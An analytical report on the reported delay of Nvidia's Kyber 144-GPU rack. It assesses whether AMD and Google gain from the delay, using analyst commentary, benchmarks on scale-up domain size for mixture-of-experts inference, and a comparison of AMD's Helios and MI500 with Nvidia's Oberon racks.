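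Seiler discloses owning shares in AMD and Alphabet, and The Motley Fool holds and recommends both stocks as well as Nvidia. Seiler therefore gains if readers find the argument convincing, but the column's claims are fairly modest. Seiler writes that the delay "could help" and describes extra market share taken from Nvidia as "just a bonus" for two companies Seiler already likes for other reasons, such as AMD's data centre CPUs and Google's own AI models.

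### What analysts and suppliers thought

Among the named market professionals who commented in the first days, Shawn Oh of NH Investment & Securities came closest to agreeing with SemiAnalysis. 凤凰网's *亚洲科技股全线杀跌，原因找到了* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg story, reports Oh as saying that the possible delay and the other details in the posts were giving alternative AI platforms a wider window to compete. Oh trades Korean shares, so the comment is better evidence of how investors took the news than of what rack buyers will do.

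Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments found it "not too surprising", in translation, that Nvidia's most ambitious design needed more time. His view that AI spending need not weaken is compatible with the argument that the delay helps AMD and Google, though the two are sometimes set against each other. If customers cut their budgets because Kyber was late, all suppliers would have less spending to compete for. If budgets hold steady, the money could go to AMD's Helios, Google's TPUs or more of Nvidia's Oberon racks.

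Zhitong Finance's *"The roadmap is intact!" NVIDIA quickly refutes rumors of delays* (2026) reports that Jordan Klein, an analyst on the trading desk at Mizuho Securities, dismissed the report of a delay as noise because investors had seen many stories about manufacturing trouble at Nvidia before. Rubin's recent memory problem supports his view. Nvidia demanded faster memory than suppliers could easily make, which held up output, but Shan and colleagues still expected Vera Rubin to be doing useful work at scale before Helios. However, suppliers could improve the memory without changing the rack, whereas Kyber's reported problem is in the rack itself, and the delay is longer than a year.

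Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge warned against reading too much into the report, but added that electricity is one of the main limits on American AI data centres and that a delay to advanced systems could give the country more time to fix some of the bottlenecks. If so, the delay hurts Nvidia less than its length suggests, because some customers could not have powered a Kyber rack in 2027 anyway. However, the same shortage restricts AMD and Google, and sites that do have power in 2027 will install other systems rather than wait for Kyber.

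A Taiwanese company that integrates Nvidia servers told reporters that even a real delay would not affect Nvidia's standing in the industry, according to Zhitong Finance. This matches what Tu's supply-chain sources said. But a buyer reconsidering plans for late 2027 would not have needed to tell such companies by July 7.

Brokers and investment sites mostly took a middle position. XTB's *Delays at Nvidia* (2026) said the delay could give competitors an important opening but would not automatically end Nvidia's dominance. It also said that the delay, if confirmed, could be a major blow to Nvidia's long-term plans. TIKR's *Nvidia Delays Next-Generation Kyber Server Architecture* took Nvidia's steady share price as a sign that investors saw the delay as a minor setback. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $82 billion, up 85% in a year, and almost all of its sales came from products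 that the delay did not affect.

Bank forecasts from that summer give little evidence of how the delay affects AMD and Google. The Miami Herald article lists five price targets for Nvidia shares, from $280 at JPMorgan to $500 at Baird, but the banks' reasons, such as demand for AI infrastructure and faster adoption of Vera Rubin, don't concern Kyber. By mid-August, analysts had raised their estimates of AMD's data centre revenue by 4.4% for the third quarter and 2.6% for 2026 as a whole, according to S&P Global. They had also more than doubled their estimate of AMD's capital spending for the quarter and cut their estimate of its free cash flow by nearly half. The higher revenue estimates don't show whether analysts expect the delay to help AMD, because they stop at the end of 2026 and Nvidia had never planned to ship Kyber before the second half of 2027.

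### What would have to be true

Put together, the commentary amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. Kyber will be late enough to leave a gap in what Nvidia can sell.
2. Buyers care enough about having more than 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain for it to affect what they order.
3. AMD or Google will have a comparable system ready during the gap.
4. Buyers can move their work to that system, and will choose to.
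5. AMD or Google can make enough of these systems to fill the orders.

If all five hold, the delay should send some high-end business to AMD or Google. The commentators did not give them equal attention.

Everyone else relied on SemiAnalysis's posts for the claim that Kyber is late. Seiler wrote only that Kyber "could be delayed" and that "questions linger", which was about the right level of caution for mid-July.

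Hardly anyone argued that the larger rack matters to buyers. 龙 thought the gap would hurt Nvidia in large-scale training, while Seiler emphasised inference in the case for AMD, and the Google chip that SemiAnalysis named is for inference. Training and inference customers have different needs, so a 144-GPU rack might be very useful to one group and much less useful to the other. SemiAnalysis also reported that customers rejected the back-to-back stopgap, which would have given them 144 GPUs too, and this is a reason to doubt that the larger size matters to them. They may still want a well-designed 144-GPU rack, but the number of GPUs alone was evidently not enough to persuade them.

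SemiAnalysis gave the best support for the claim that a comparable product exists, since it at least named two. The claim about timing is harder to support. Wccftech put the launch of AMD's MI500 at around the second half of 2027, when Kyber was originally due. If Kyber slips to the second half of 2028, AMD would have a lead of roughly a year, which an equally long delay at AMD would erase. AMD could benefit before the MI500 ships, because large buyers often commit a year or two in advance. A customer who lost confidence in Kyber in July 2026 could have begun talks with AMD that month.

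The commentators disagreed about how readily customers would switch from Nvidia. Seiler pointed to better software and some big deals that AMD had already won, but didn't name the customers. The Miami Herald article warned that customers will test alternatives but that moving serious work away from Nvidia "isn't simple". Shan and colleagues had more evidence than either, because they use AMD's software daily and could name Anthropic and Microsoft as customers for its new chips.

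Supply got the least attention, even though the argument depends on Nvidia reportedly being unable to manufacture Kyber. The Miami Herald article suggested that AMD could now pitch customers on "supply availability" but gave no figures. Seiler assumed that TPUs carry no risk of delay. Shan and colleagues did examine AMD's production, and they listed the difficulty of building Helios as one of the two major risks to the company.

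Even if every premise is true, the delay may explain little of AMD's and Google's gains. Both companies were winning customers before July 5, and they would win some of their 2027 business even if Kyber were on time. The strongest evidence for the argument would be contracts signed after the report, for delivery in late 2027 or 2028, by buyers who had been planning to install Kyber.

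## How much is a 144-chip rack worth over a 72-chip rack?

If buyers don't much care whether 72 or 144 GPUs share a scale-up domain, a Kyber delay gives them little reason to consider AMD or Google. The previous jump, from eight GPUs to 72, made each GPU about four times as productive for some kinds of inference. Doubling that to 144 will probably do much less for the models in use today, because most of the measured gain comes from the first 16 or 32 GPUs. No customer has a Kyber rack to test, so any estimate must rely on tests of smaller groups of GPUs.

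### Work that needs fast links

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which include most of the largest language models, gain the most from a larger rack. Each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025 with 671 billion parameters, has 256 experts per layer. Each token goes to eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token, so the model does only a fraction of the arithmetic that using all its parameters would take.

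Engineers usually place the experts on different GPUs. At each expert layer, every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts, which send back the results. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* puts the total at roughly 120 exchanges per pass through R1.

Putting all the experts on a few GPUs would save much of this traffic, but the GPUs would then spend more time reading memory. A GPU has to read an expert's parameters from HBM before using it, whether the expert is needed for one token or a hundred. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts per layer. As SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* explains, each GPU holds 96 of them when they are spread over four GPUs, and 24 when they are spread over 16. With 16 GPUs, each one has a quarter as much to read, and each expert serves tokens from four times as many GPUs.

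Tensor parallelism, which cuts tables of numbers into strips and divides them among GPUs, also needs fast links. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes it as good for small batches but says it requires a lot of communication. Adding GPUs makes the strips thinner, and eventually the GPUs spend more time swapping results than multiplying.

Long contexts are another reason to link many GPUs. A model keeps intermediate results for every token it has already read (the KV cache) and rereads them each time it writes a new one. In the recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its AgentX benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens. Several GPUs can each hold part of one user's cache and read their parts at the same time, but they then have to combine the results at every layer. Some models limit the split. In MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, the cache can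 be split only two ways, even when eight GPUs share the model.

Small models gain almost nothing from a bigger domain. If a model fits on one GPU or one eight-GPU server, the operator can run many copies side by side, and the copies don't need to exchange data.

### One exchange across two racks

Suppose each of 144 GPUs has D terabytes to send, divided evenly among the other 143. In a Kyber rack each GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second, so the exchange takes D/1.8 seconds, or about 0.56D seconds.

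If the same 144 GPUs are split between two 72-GPU racks, each GPU has 71 of its 143 destinations in its own rack and 72 in the other, so just over half the data has to cross the scale-out network. At 0.2 terabytes per second, this takes about 2.5D seconds. The rest stays on NVLink, takes 0.28D seconds and can travel at the same time. The whole exchange therefore takes about 4.5 times as long as in one domain.

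The speeds need checking, because Nvidia has published different figures. The 1.8 terabytes per second for Kyber comes from Patel and colleagues' description of Rubin Ultra. For the Rubin rack now on sale, Nvidia gave an NVLink speed of 3.6 terabytes per second in March 2026, with both directions combined, which is also 1.8 each way. Nvidia's current specification lists 3, or 1.5 each way. It lists a combined network speed of 0.45 terabytes per second, or 0.225 each way, which probably includes a separate processor for storage traffic. With 1.5 and 0.225 in place of 1.8 and 0.2, the two-rack exchange takes about 3.4 times as long as the single-rack one.

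Software can shrink the gap further. If each token needs eight experts chosen at random, about four will be in the other rack. The simple method sends four copies of the token across the network, but one is enough if a GPU in the other rack forwards it over NVLink. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this forwarding in DeepEP, a communication library from DeepSeek. Forwarding would cut the traffic between racks from D/2 to about D/8, and the time to about 0.63D seconds, not much more than the 0.56D of a single domain. But the extra stop adds a delay, so DeepEP uses forwarding for training and for reading prompts, and sends tokens directly when a model is writing its answer and even microseconds of delay matter.

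### Keeping each copy in one rack

Engineers can avoid sending data between racks by putting a full copy of the model in each rack. Each copy serves different users, so the racks exchange no data while the models generate text.

A 72-chip rack usually has enough memory for inference. A Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.5 terabytes at a little over four bits per parameter. That fits in the memory of six of the rack's 72 GPUs and leaves about 19 terabytes for users' KV caches. At the same number of bits per parameter, a model of about 19 trillion parameters would still leave half of the rack's memory free.

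Running one copy of Kimi K3 across 144 GPUs, instead of two copies across 72 each, frees roughly 10 of each GPU's 288 gigabytes, or less than 4%. The model takes up about 21 gigabytes on each GPU when 72 share a copy, and about 10 when 144 do.

Training needs far more memory. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, so Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, more than two Rubin racks can hold. Training a model that size has to use the scale-out network whether each rack holds 72 or 144 of today's GPUs. Engineers usually keep only the busiest traffic, such as the exchange between the model's experts, inside a rack.

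*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia's training software had been assigning GPUs to expert groups without checking which rack they were in, so groups could be split between racks. Keeping each group in one rack raised throughput on GB200 racks by 20% while training the model the paper describes. That gain is useful but far below the factor of 4.5 in the worked example, because exchanges between GPUs take up only part of the training time and some groups may have been in one rack already.

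### From eight GPUs to 72

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, compares systems at equal speed for the user. An operator can serve many users at once slowly at low cost, or a few users quickly at a higher cost. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek R1 on GB200 NVL72 racks and on B200 servers, which have the same generation of GPU in groups of eight. Each request had about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. GPUs in both systems could send 900 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in the same rack or server. To reach GPUs outside its group of eight, a B200 had to use a network that carried 50 gigabytes per second.

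| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | B200, tokens per second per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The large domain makes the biggest difference at medium generation speeds. At a low speed, such as 25 tokens per second, each GPU handles tokens for so many users that it can keep calculating while data travels, so the slower network hardly matters. The same is true of overnight batch jobs, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

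At the other end, there are so few tokens that the amount of data hardly matters either. Li and colleagues found that with only a few tokens per GPU, sending the data itself would take less than a microsecond on NVLink, but the full exchange took tens of microseconds, mostly because of fixed overhead such as GPUs waiting for each other. A 72-GPU rack can even be much slower than eight GPUs with specialized software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, software built to serve one user at a time as fast as possible, generated 340 tokens per second with the model GLM-5 on eight B200s. The best earlier result was 181, from a GB300 NVL72 rack with ordinary software.

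The peak of 4.39 is less certain than it looks. SemiAnalysis lists runs for the rack at 91 and 164 tokens per second but none in between, so the figure for 125 seems to be an interpolation. The rack also costs 13% more per GPU, which reduces its peak advantage per dollar to 3.87 times.

SemiAnalysis places ordinary chat and reasoning services "squarely inside" the range of speeds where the rack does best. However, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July that 150 tokens per second was about 50% faster than the "fast mode" on frontier models, which puts fast mode at around 100. If so, premium services gain the most from the rack, and ordinary ones run at speeds where its lead was a third or less.

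In another InferenceX comparison, using Kimi K2.5, the rack's best throughput was 3.13 times that of the B200s. But it reached this with a group of only eight GPUs generating the answers, the same number as in a B200 server. The rack also used separate GPUs to process prompts and generate answers, while the B200s used the same GPUs for both. So a good part of the difference probably comes from the software set-up.

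With MiniMax M3, eight-GPU servers did better than the 72-GPU rack. In one comparison on the SemiAnalysis site, a B300 server processed 14,577 tokens per second per GPU at $0.043 per million tokens, against 13,103 at $0.049 for the GB300 NVL72. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this to the software that assigns requests to GPUs, which can become a bottleneck, and to a lack of well-tuned code for spreading this model over many GPUs. A buyer pays for the large domain whether or not the software uses it well, and a 144-GPU rack would need even more of this tuning.

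### Where the gains level off

None of the listed R1 runs used all 72 GPUs in the rack. The widest expert group had 32 GPUs, with at most another 12 to process prompts, which left at least 28 free for other work. An operator could fit more of these groups into a Kyber rack, but could also run more of them by adding a second Oberon rack.

Li and colleagues at Nvidia measured the effect of group size directly by running one expert layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72 rack. The layer has 384 experts and uses six per token. The table gives the time in microseconds for the fastest of the three programs they tried.

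| Tokens per GPU | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 32 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| 16 | 66.4 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| 128 | 179.3 | 121.0 | 91.2 | 86.6 |

With 128 tokens per GPU, going from eight GPUs to 16 cut the layer's time by a third, but going from 32 to 64 cut it by only 5%. With 16 tokens per GPU, going from 32 to 64 made the layer slightly slower. With one token per GPU, a bigger group never helped, because each GPU uses about the same number of experts however many it holds. Very large batches don't benefit much either, because each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic whatever the group's size.

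These tests also assume that tokens are spread evenly over the GPUs. In real use, some experts receive more tokens than others. With 64 GPUs, each GPU holds six of this model's experts. With 128, each would hold three, so a GPU with a heavily used expert would have fewer lightly used ones to balance it. The other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one.

Training shows a similar pattern. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) timed expert layers from four models on GB300 racks, with groups of 16 and 64 GPUs. With 2,048 tokens per GPU, the forward and backward passes together took 21% less time in the 64-GPU group for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 11% less for Kimi K2.7 Code and 8% less for GLM-5.2, but 7% more for Qwen3.5.

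The gains were small because there was less left to gain, not because NVLink slows down in large groups. In a separate test by Sul and colleagues, sending tokens to their experts took 638 microseconds with either 32 or 64 GPUs. Cursor, the coding company where several of them work, used groups of 32 in a production training run on 512 GPUs, although its racks had room for groups of 64. Better software for the expert layers then raised the throughput of the whole run by 41% with no change to the racks.

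Very large clusters may be an exception. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) compares domain sizes for training a model with 480 billion parameters. On about 8,000 GPUs, domain size made no significant difference because the scale-out network could keep up. On 32,000, utilisation was 87% with domains of 32 GPUs but 68% with domains of eight. Frontier laboratories now plan much larger clusters, so the domain size beyond which there is no further benefit may also have risen.

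Newer chips and models also strengthen the case for bigger domains. Sul and colleagues note that Rubin does low-precision arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the GB300, while its NVLink is only 1.67 times as fast, so its GPUs will spend a larger share of their time on communication. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, more than twice as many as Kimi K2.5. Spreading them over 64 GPUs still leaves 14 experts on each GPU, so there is more to gain from widening the group. But K3 sends each token to 16 experts instead of eight, which adds traffic.

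For current models, a 144-chip domain probably adds between a few per cent and perhaps 20% to throughput at the speeds where it helps, and nothing at many others. It could add considerably more for a model designed around it. Laboratories choose the number and size of a model's experts partly to suit the machines they have, and none has yet had a Kyber rack to design for.

### More silicon or a bigger domain?

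Kyber was also supposed to contain much more silicon than Oberon, with 576 compute dies by the original count in heise online's *Kyber Rack*. With the reported switch to two-die packages, the numbers are:

| Rack | Packages | Compute dies per package | Compute dies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberon with the smaller Rubin Ultra | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Kyber with the smaller Rubin Ultra | 144 | 2 | 288 |
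| Kyber as first planned | 144 | 4 | 576 |

The planned Kyber rack would have had four times as many dies as this Oberon rack, because it would have held twice as many packages, each with twice as many dies. Fixing the midplane would bring back only the doubling in packages.

Buyers can make up for the missing silicon by ordering more racks. Two Oberon racks have as many dies as the reduced Kyber, and four have as many as the original. The extra racks take up more floor space and need more networking equipment, but most of the electricity goes to the chips, so a site with a fixed power supply could probably run about the same number of dies either way. However, extra Oberon racks can't provide a single domain of 144 GPUs.

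The smaller package might even make Kyber's links less of a bottleneck. If Nvidia keeps NVLink at 1.8 terabytes per second per package, each die in a two-die package would get 0.9, compared with 0.45 in a four-die package. However, dies in the same package can exchange data without NVLink, so the four-die version would have relied on it less.

Chip improvements have recently mattered more than domain size. The GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks all have 72 GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, the GB300 delivered up to 2.31 times as much work per dollar as the GB200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because 50% more memory per GPU allowed a set-up that did not fit on the older rack. Ibarra and colleagues compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 on DeepSeek R1, using results that the cloud company CoreWeave obtained on a pre-production rack. Vera Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per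 megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many at 200.

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* has since reported a far higher figure, up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX coding sessions. An "up to" figure can come from a speed that the older system barely reaches. Ibarra and colleagues found that Vera Rubin's lead rose to 5.4 times at 300 tokens per second, mainly because the GB300 was at its limit. Still, even a twofold gain from a new chip in the same 72-GPU rack is more than Li and colleagues or Sul and colleagues got from doubling the size of an expert group. A buyer choosing a system for late 2027 therefore has good reason to consider the speed and memory of each GPU before the number of GPUs in a rack.

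## Could AMD's racks win high-end business?

AMD's first rack-scale system, Helios, reached customers in the third quarter of 2026. It joins 72 GPUs, the same number as Nvidia's Oberon racks, so it can't replace Kyber for a buyer who wanted a 144-GPU domain. Helios offers more memory per GPU and, by AMD's estimate, more work per dollar. AMD's competitor to a 144-GPU rack would be Helios's successor, the MI500, which AMD has promised for 2027.

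### Inside a Helios rack

Each of the rack's 18 compute trays holds four MI455X GPUs and one AMD Venice CPU. In a technical post, AMD lists 432 gigabytes of HBM for each GPU and 31 terabytes for all 72. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others (1.8 in each direction), for a total of about 260 terabytes per second across the rack.

The GPUs communicate through Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), an open standard that lets one GPU read and write another's memory. A consortium of companies maintains it, whereas Nvidia alone controls NVLink. But switch chips made for UALink were not ready in time. Astera Labs, which makes connection chips, told investors in early 2026 that it expected the first UALink systems to ramp up in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*.

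AMD therefore wraps UALink messages in Ethernet packets and sends them through Ethernet switches, which it calls UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). A year before the launch, SemiAnalysis's *AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) said that the new GPUs would use UALoE and not true UALink. Tom's Hardware (2026) warned that Ethernet may slow work that depends heavily on the links, and also expected versions with true UALink.

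The rack's six switch trays hold 12 Tomahawk 6 chips from Broadcom. Each GPU has 72 lanes, six to every chip, so data passes through only one switch, as in an NVL72 rack. Broadcom did not design the chip for groups of 72, and 80 of each chip's 512 lanes go unused. Broadcom was the only company selling a fast enough Ethernet switch, according to Shan and colleagues, so for now AMD has only one switch supplier despite using an open standard.

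Spreading the lanes evenly across the switches limits how much bandwidth the rack loses when one fails. By AMD's figures, losing one of the 12 switches reduces bandwidth by about 8%, and losing a switch tray reduces it by about 17%. The rack reroutes traffic automatically, and a technician can pull out a tray while the others keep running.

AMD doesn't build or sell its Helios rack itself. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale". HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Bull sell their own versions, and the manufacturers Sanmina and Wiwynn also supply systems. AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion to get its rack engineers, then sold ZT's factories to Sanmina for $3 billion. The Next Platform is "reasonably certain" that Sanmina is the partner building the first racks (*AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs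 On Track*, 2026).

The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a Meta design twice the usual width. It leaves more room for cables and cooling but takes up more floor space. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put the price at $5 million to $5.5 million, or roughly $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU.

### Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72

Helios competes today with the Vera Rubin NVL72. The figures below are the makers' specifications, mostly as reported by Tom's Hardware and Shan et al. They describe the most the hardware can do, and none was measured while running a model.

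| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| HBM per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM per rack | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory speed per GPU | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Peak eight-bit speed per GPU | 20 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Peak four-bit speed per rack | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 or 3.6 exaflops, depending on the method |
| Scale-up speed per GPU, each way | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s as of March 2026, 1.5 in the current specification |
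| Scale-out speed per GPU, each way | 0.2 TB/s with two network cards, 0.3 with three | About 0.2 TB/s |

The four-bit figures are the hardest to compare. AMD claims a 15% lead, which implies about 2.5 exaflops for Nvidia's rack, but Nvidia advertises 3.6. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* explains that Nvidia's higher figure is for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, while AMD based its comparison on Nvidia's figure for ordinary arithmetic.

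AMD also advertises over 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Nvidia, but that requires three network cards per GPU. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to install two, which would make the racks about equal in scale-out bandwidth.

AMD's main sales claim is that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar. According to a footnote in the launch release from AMD (2026), this is an estimate for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, based on long prompts and AMD's own projection of hourly prices. Nvidia could cancel a 30% lead by cutting its price by about 23%. Futurum Group seems right to call modelled throughput "a thesis rather than a procurement mandate".

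The better independent evidence is about AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, which comes in servers of eight. SemiAnalysis found that it beat Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack on performance per dollar at some speeds when running Kimi K3. This shows that AMD can compete on some current work even without a large scale-up domain, but not how well 72 of the new GPUs work together.

Memory is AMD's most dependable advantage, because capacity doesn't depend on a forecast. Kimi K3, which needs six Rubin GPUs, would fit on four MI455Xs, or one Helios tray. That would leave nearly 30 terabytes in the Helios rack for users' KV caches, compared with about 19 in the Nvidia rack. When memory is the limit, an operator could serve about 50% more users on the Helios rack.

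AMD's memory advantage could last into 2027. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* describes 48-gigabyte memory stacks for Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia sells a two-die package with eight of these stacks, each package would have 384 gigabytes, still less than the MI455X. An Oberon rack of those packages would hold about 28 terabytes.

But not every Helios customer will get these specifications. Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders are for a reduced MI455 with half the compute dies and six shorter memory stacks. They say it would have about 144 gigabytes, a third of the normal MI455's memory. Meta's infrastructure teams chose it for recommending posts and adverts, and TBD Lab, the Meta group that builds frontier models, reportedly has no interest in it. A large order from Meta is therefore not necessarily a win in the high-end market.

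### Was Helios late?

SemiAnalysis predicted a delay to Helios five months before its Kyber report, so the outcome is a useful test of its reliability. In November 2025, AMD (2025) expected Helios to be available in the third quarter of 2026. On February 16, in *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) predicted engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026. They expected "the mass production ramp and first production tokens" only by the second quarter of 2027 because of manufacturing delays.

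Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice president for software, replied on X that the assessment was wrong and that Helios was "on target for 2H 2026". His reply didn't settle the matter, because SemiAnalysis also expected some production in that half-year. Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data centre business, was more specific on a call with analysts. He denied any significant problem with heat and said he was "highly confident of ramping Helios in high volume in the second half".

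Outsiders offered several explanations for the supposed delay. Investors had heard rumours of overheating, Wccftech suspected the new two-nanometre manufacturing process, and Tom's Hardware raised UALink as a possible cause. In July, Shan and colleagues, relying partly on checks with suppliers, instead blamed slow rack production on "flyover" cables, which run above the circuit boards. Each switch tray contains 1,728 pairs of these wires, and any of them can fail during assembly. Nvidia had struggled with similar cables in its Blackwell racks and removed them from the compute trays of Vera Rubin.

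Helios also needs more than 550 retimers, chips that receive a weakened signal and send on a clean copy. Nvidia's rack uses none on its backplane. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to AMD's weaker signalling circuits, and say technicians have to tune the retimers when they start up a rack. AMD says that flyover cables lose less signal than a circuit board and improve manufacturing yield, and that retimers make the links more robust. Both accounts could be true, since cables can carry a signal well and still be tedious to install.

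On July 23, AMD said that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On November 3, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that the company had started shipping the MI455X in volume during that quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online and were running their latest models on them, as Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports. A week earlier Meta had said that its own first racks were running, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. (Wheatley calls them "Helion" racks, the name of AMD's new CPU rack, but the context suggests Helios.)

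The forecast of first production tokens in 2027 was therefore almost certainly wrong. It could be right only if "production" means serving paying users, which Su did not say the racks were doing.

The forecast for mass production is harder to judge. Su used "volume" to refer to chips, and customers had only their "first" racks. In the same call, she said Helios production was still at an early stage, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD expected a large increase in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were to begin shipping. It also expected its AI business to overtake its server CPUs in revenue. That increase would put the ramp about two quarters ahead of SemiAnalysis's date. But the biggest deployments come later. OpenAI plans to speed up its installations throughout 2027, and Anthropic will start its main deployment in the first half of that year, according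 to Stegmüller's *Anthropic plant bis zu 2 GW*.

SemiAnalysis thus seems to have been right that Helios was hard to manufacture, but too pessimistic about how long AMD would need. This is only one case, but it is a reason to take the reported fault in Kyber's midplane more seriously than the reported length of the delay. AMD responded by promising high volume in a specific half-year, and then delivered at least some of it. Nvidia has denied the Kyber delay without giving a date, so the success of AMD's denial does little to support Nvidia's.

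### The MI500

AMD's July roadmap puts the MI500 GPUs in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028. The MI500's rack, Helios 500, will have new CPUs and network chips. The roadmap gives no separate date for the rack, but AMD said in November 2025 that it would launch in 2027.

If AMD repeats the Helios schedule, the first customers would get racks in late 2027 and most of the volume would arrive in 2028. Nvidia would also need time to ramp up Kyber, so AMD could keep most of its lead if Kyber arrives in the second half of 2028. Su said in November that several frontier laboratories were already working with AMD to tune the MI500 for deployments of several gigawatts. This is evidence that high-end buyers are interested, but AMD was courting them before the Kyber report.

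The expected scale-up domain of 256 GPUs comes from SemiAnalysis, and Chen and colleagues had already published that figure in June 2025. AMD's roadmap release doesn't give a number. Since 256 doesn't divide evenly by three, presumably one of the three racks holds mostly switches and the other two hold 128 GPUs each.

Today's Broadcom switch chips should be able to connect 256 MI500 GPUs. If each GPU had 72 lanes, like the MI455X, they would need 18,432 lanes in total. Thirty-six of the chips provide exactly that many. Each GPU would have two lanes to every chip, so data would still pass through only one switch between GPUs.

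Distance is the bigger problem. Three racks as wide as Helios would span more than three metres side by side, which is too far for ordinary copper links. AMD already needs retimers to cross a single rack. Connecting 256 GPUs at today's 144 pairs of wires per GPU would also take 36,864 pairs, compared with 10,368 in Helios. That is why AMD is expected to switch to optics or package-mounted copper cables, but it has not shipped a rack with either.

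The MI500's package is another risk. Mujtaba describes the chip as having four dies, and Nvidia reportedly abandoned a four-die design for Rubin Ultra because of warping and poor yield. AMD does have experience with very large packages. The MI455X has eight compute dies stacked on two larger ones, and Shan and colleagues call its package the largest of its type now shipping. AMD may therefore handle a big package better than Nvidia did, but because its packages are already so large, it can enlarge them less before it meets the same problem.

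If the links between racks are late, AMD could presumably sell the MI500 in single racks, much as Nvidia can sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon. AMD would then have no large advantage in domain size, and buyers would again choose based on memory, speed, price and software.

### Moving a model to AMD

A GPU runs a model as many small programs called kernels, each of which does one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To run kernels written in CUDA on AMD's GPUs, engineers have to convert or rewrite them for ROCm, AMD's software. They then have to tune them, because a kernel that works may still be several times slower than a well-tuned one.

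AMD has lost high-end business before because of weak software. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X in 2023 because of unreliable memory and poor software. Microsoft then skipped two generations and came back only for Helios.

Large AI services typically combine three techniques. They use four-bit numbers, assign separate GPUs to reading prompts and writing answers, and spread a model's experts over many GPUs. By early 2026, AMD's ROCm software could run most such techniques well individually, but not in combination. Patel and colleagues found in February that AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 when it used some of these techniques, but not when it used all three. They put AMD more than six months behind.

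Some combinations also produced wrong answers, which an operator who measured only speed would not have noticed. Before March 2026, one set-up for DeepSeek R1 scored near zero on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while a simpler set-up scored above 95%. AMD fixed that fault, but in July a different fault still cut the score from about 94% to 80% when the system handled exactly 64 requests at once.

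AMD has since improved quickly. On one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold rise in throughput on the MI355X in 26 days. The gain was that large partly because the model ran so badly at first. A buyer who wants to run a new model on the day it is released would care about that initial performance as much as the improvement.

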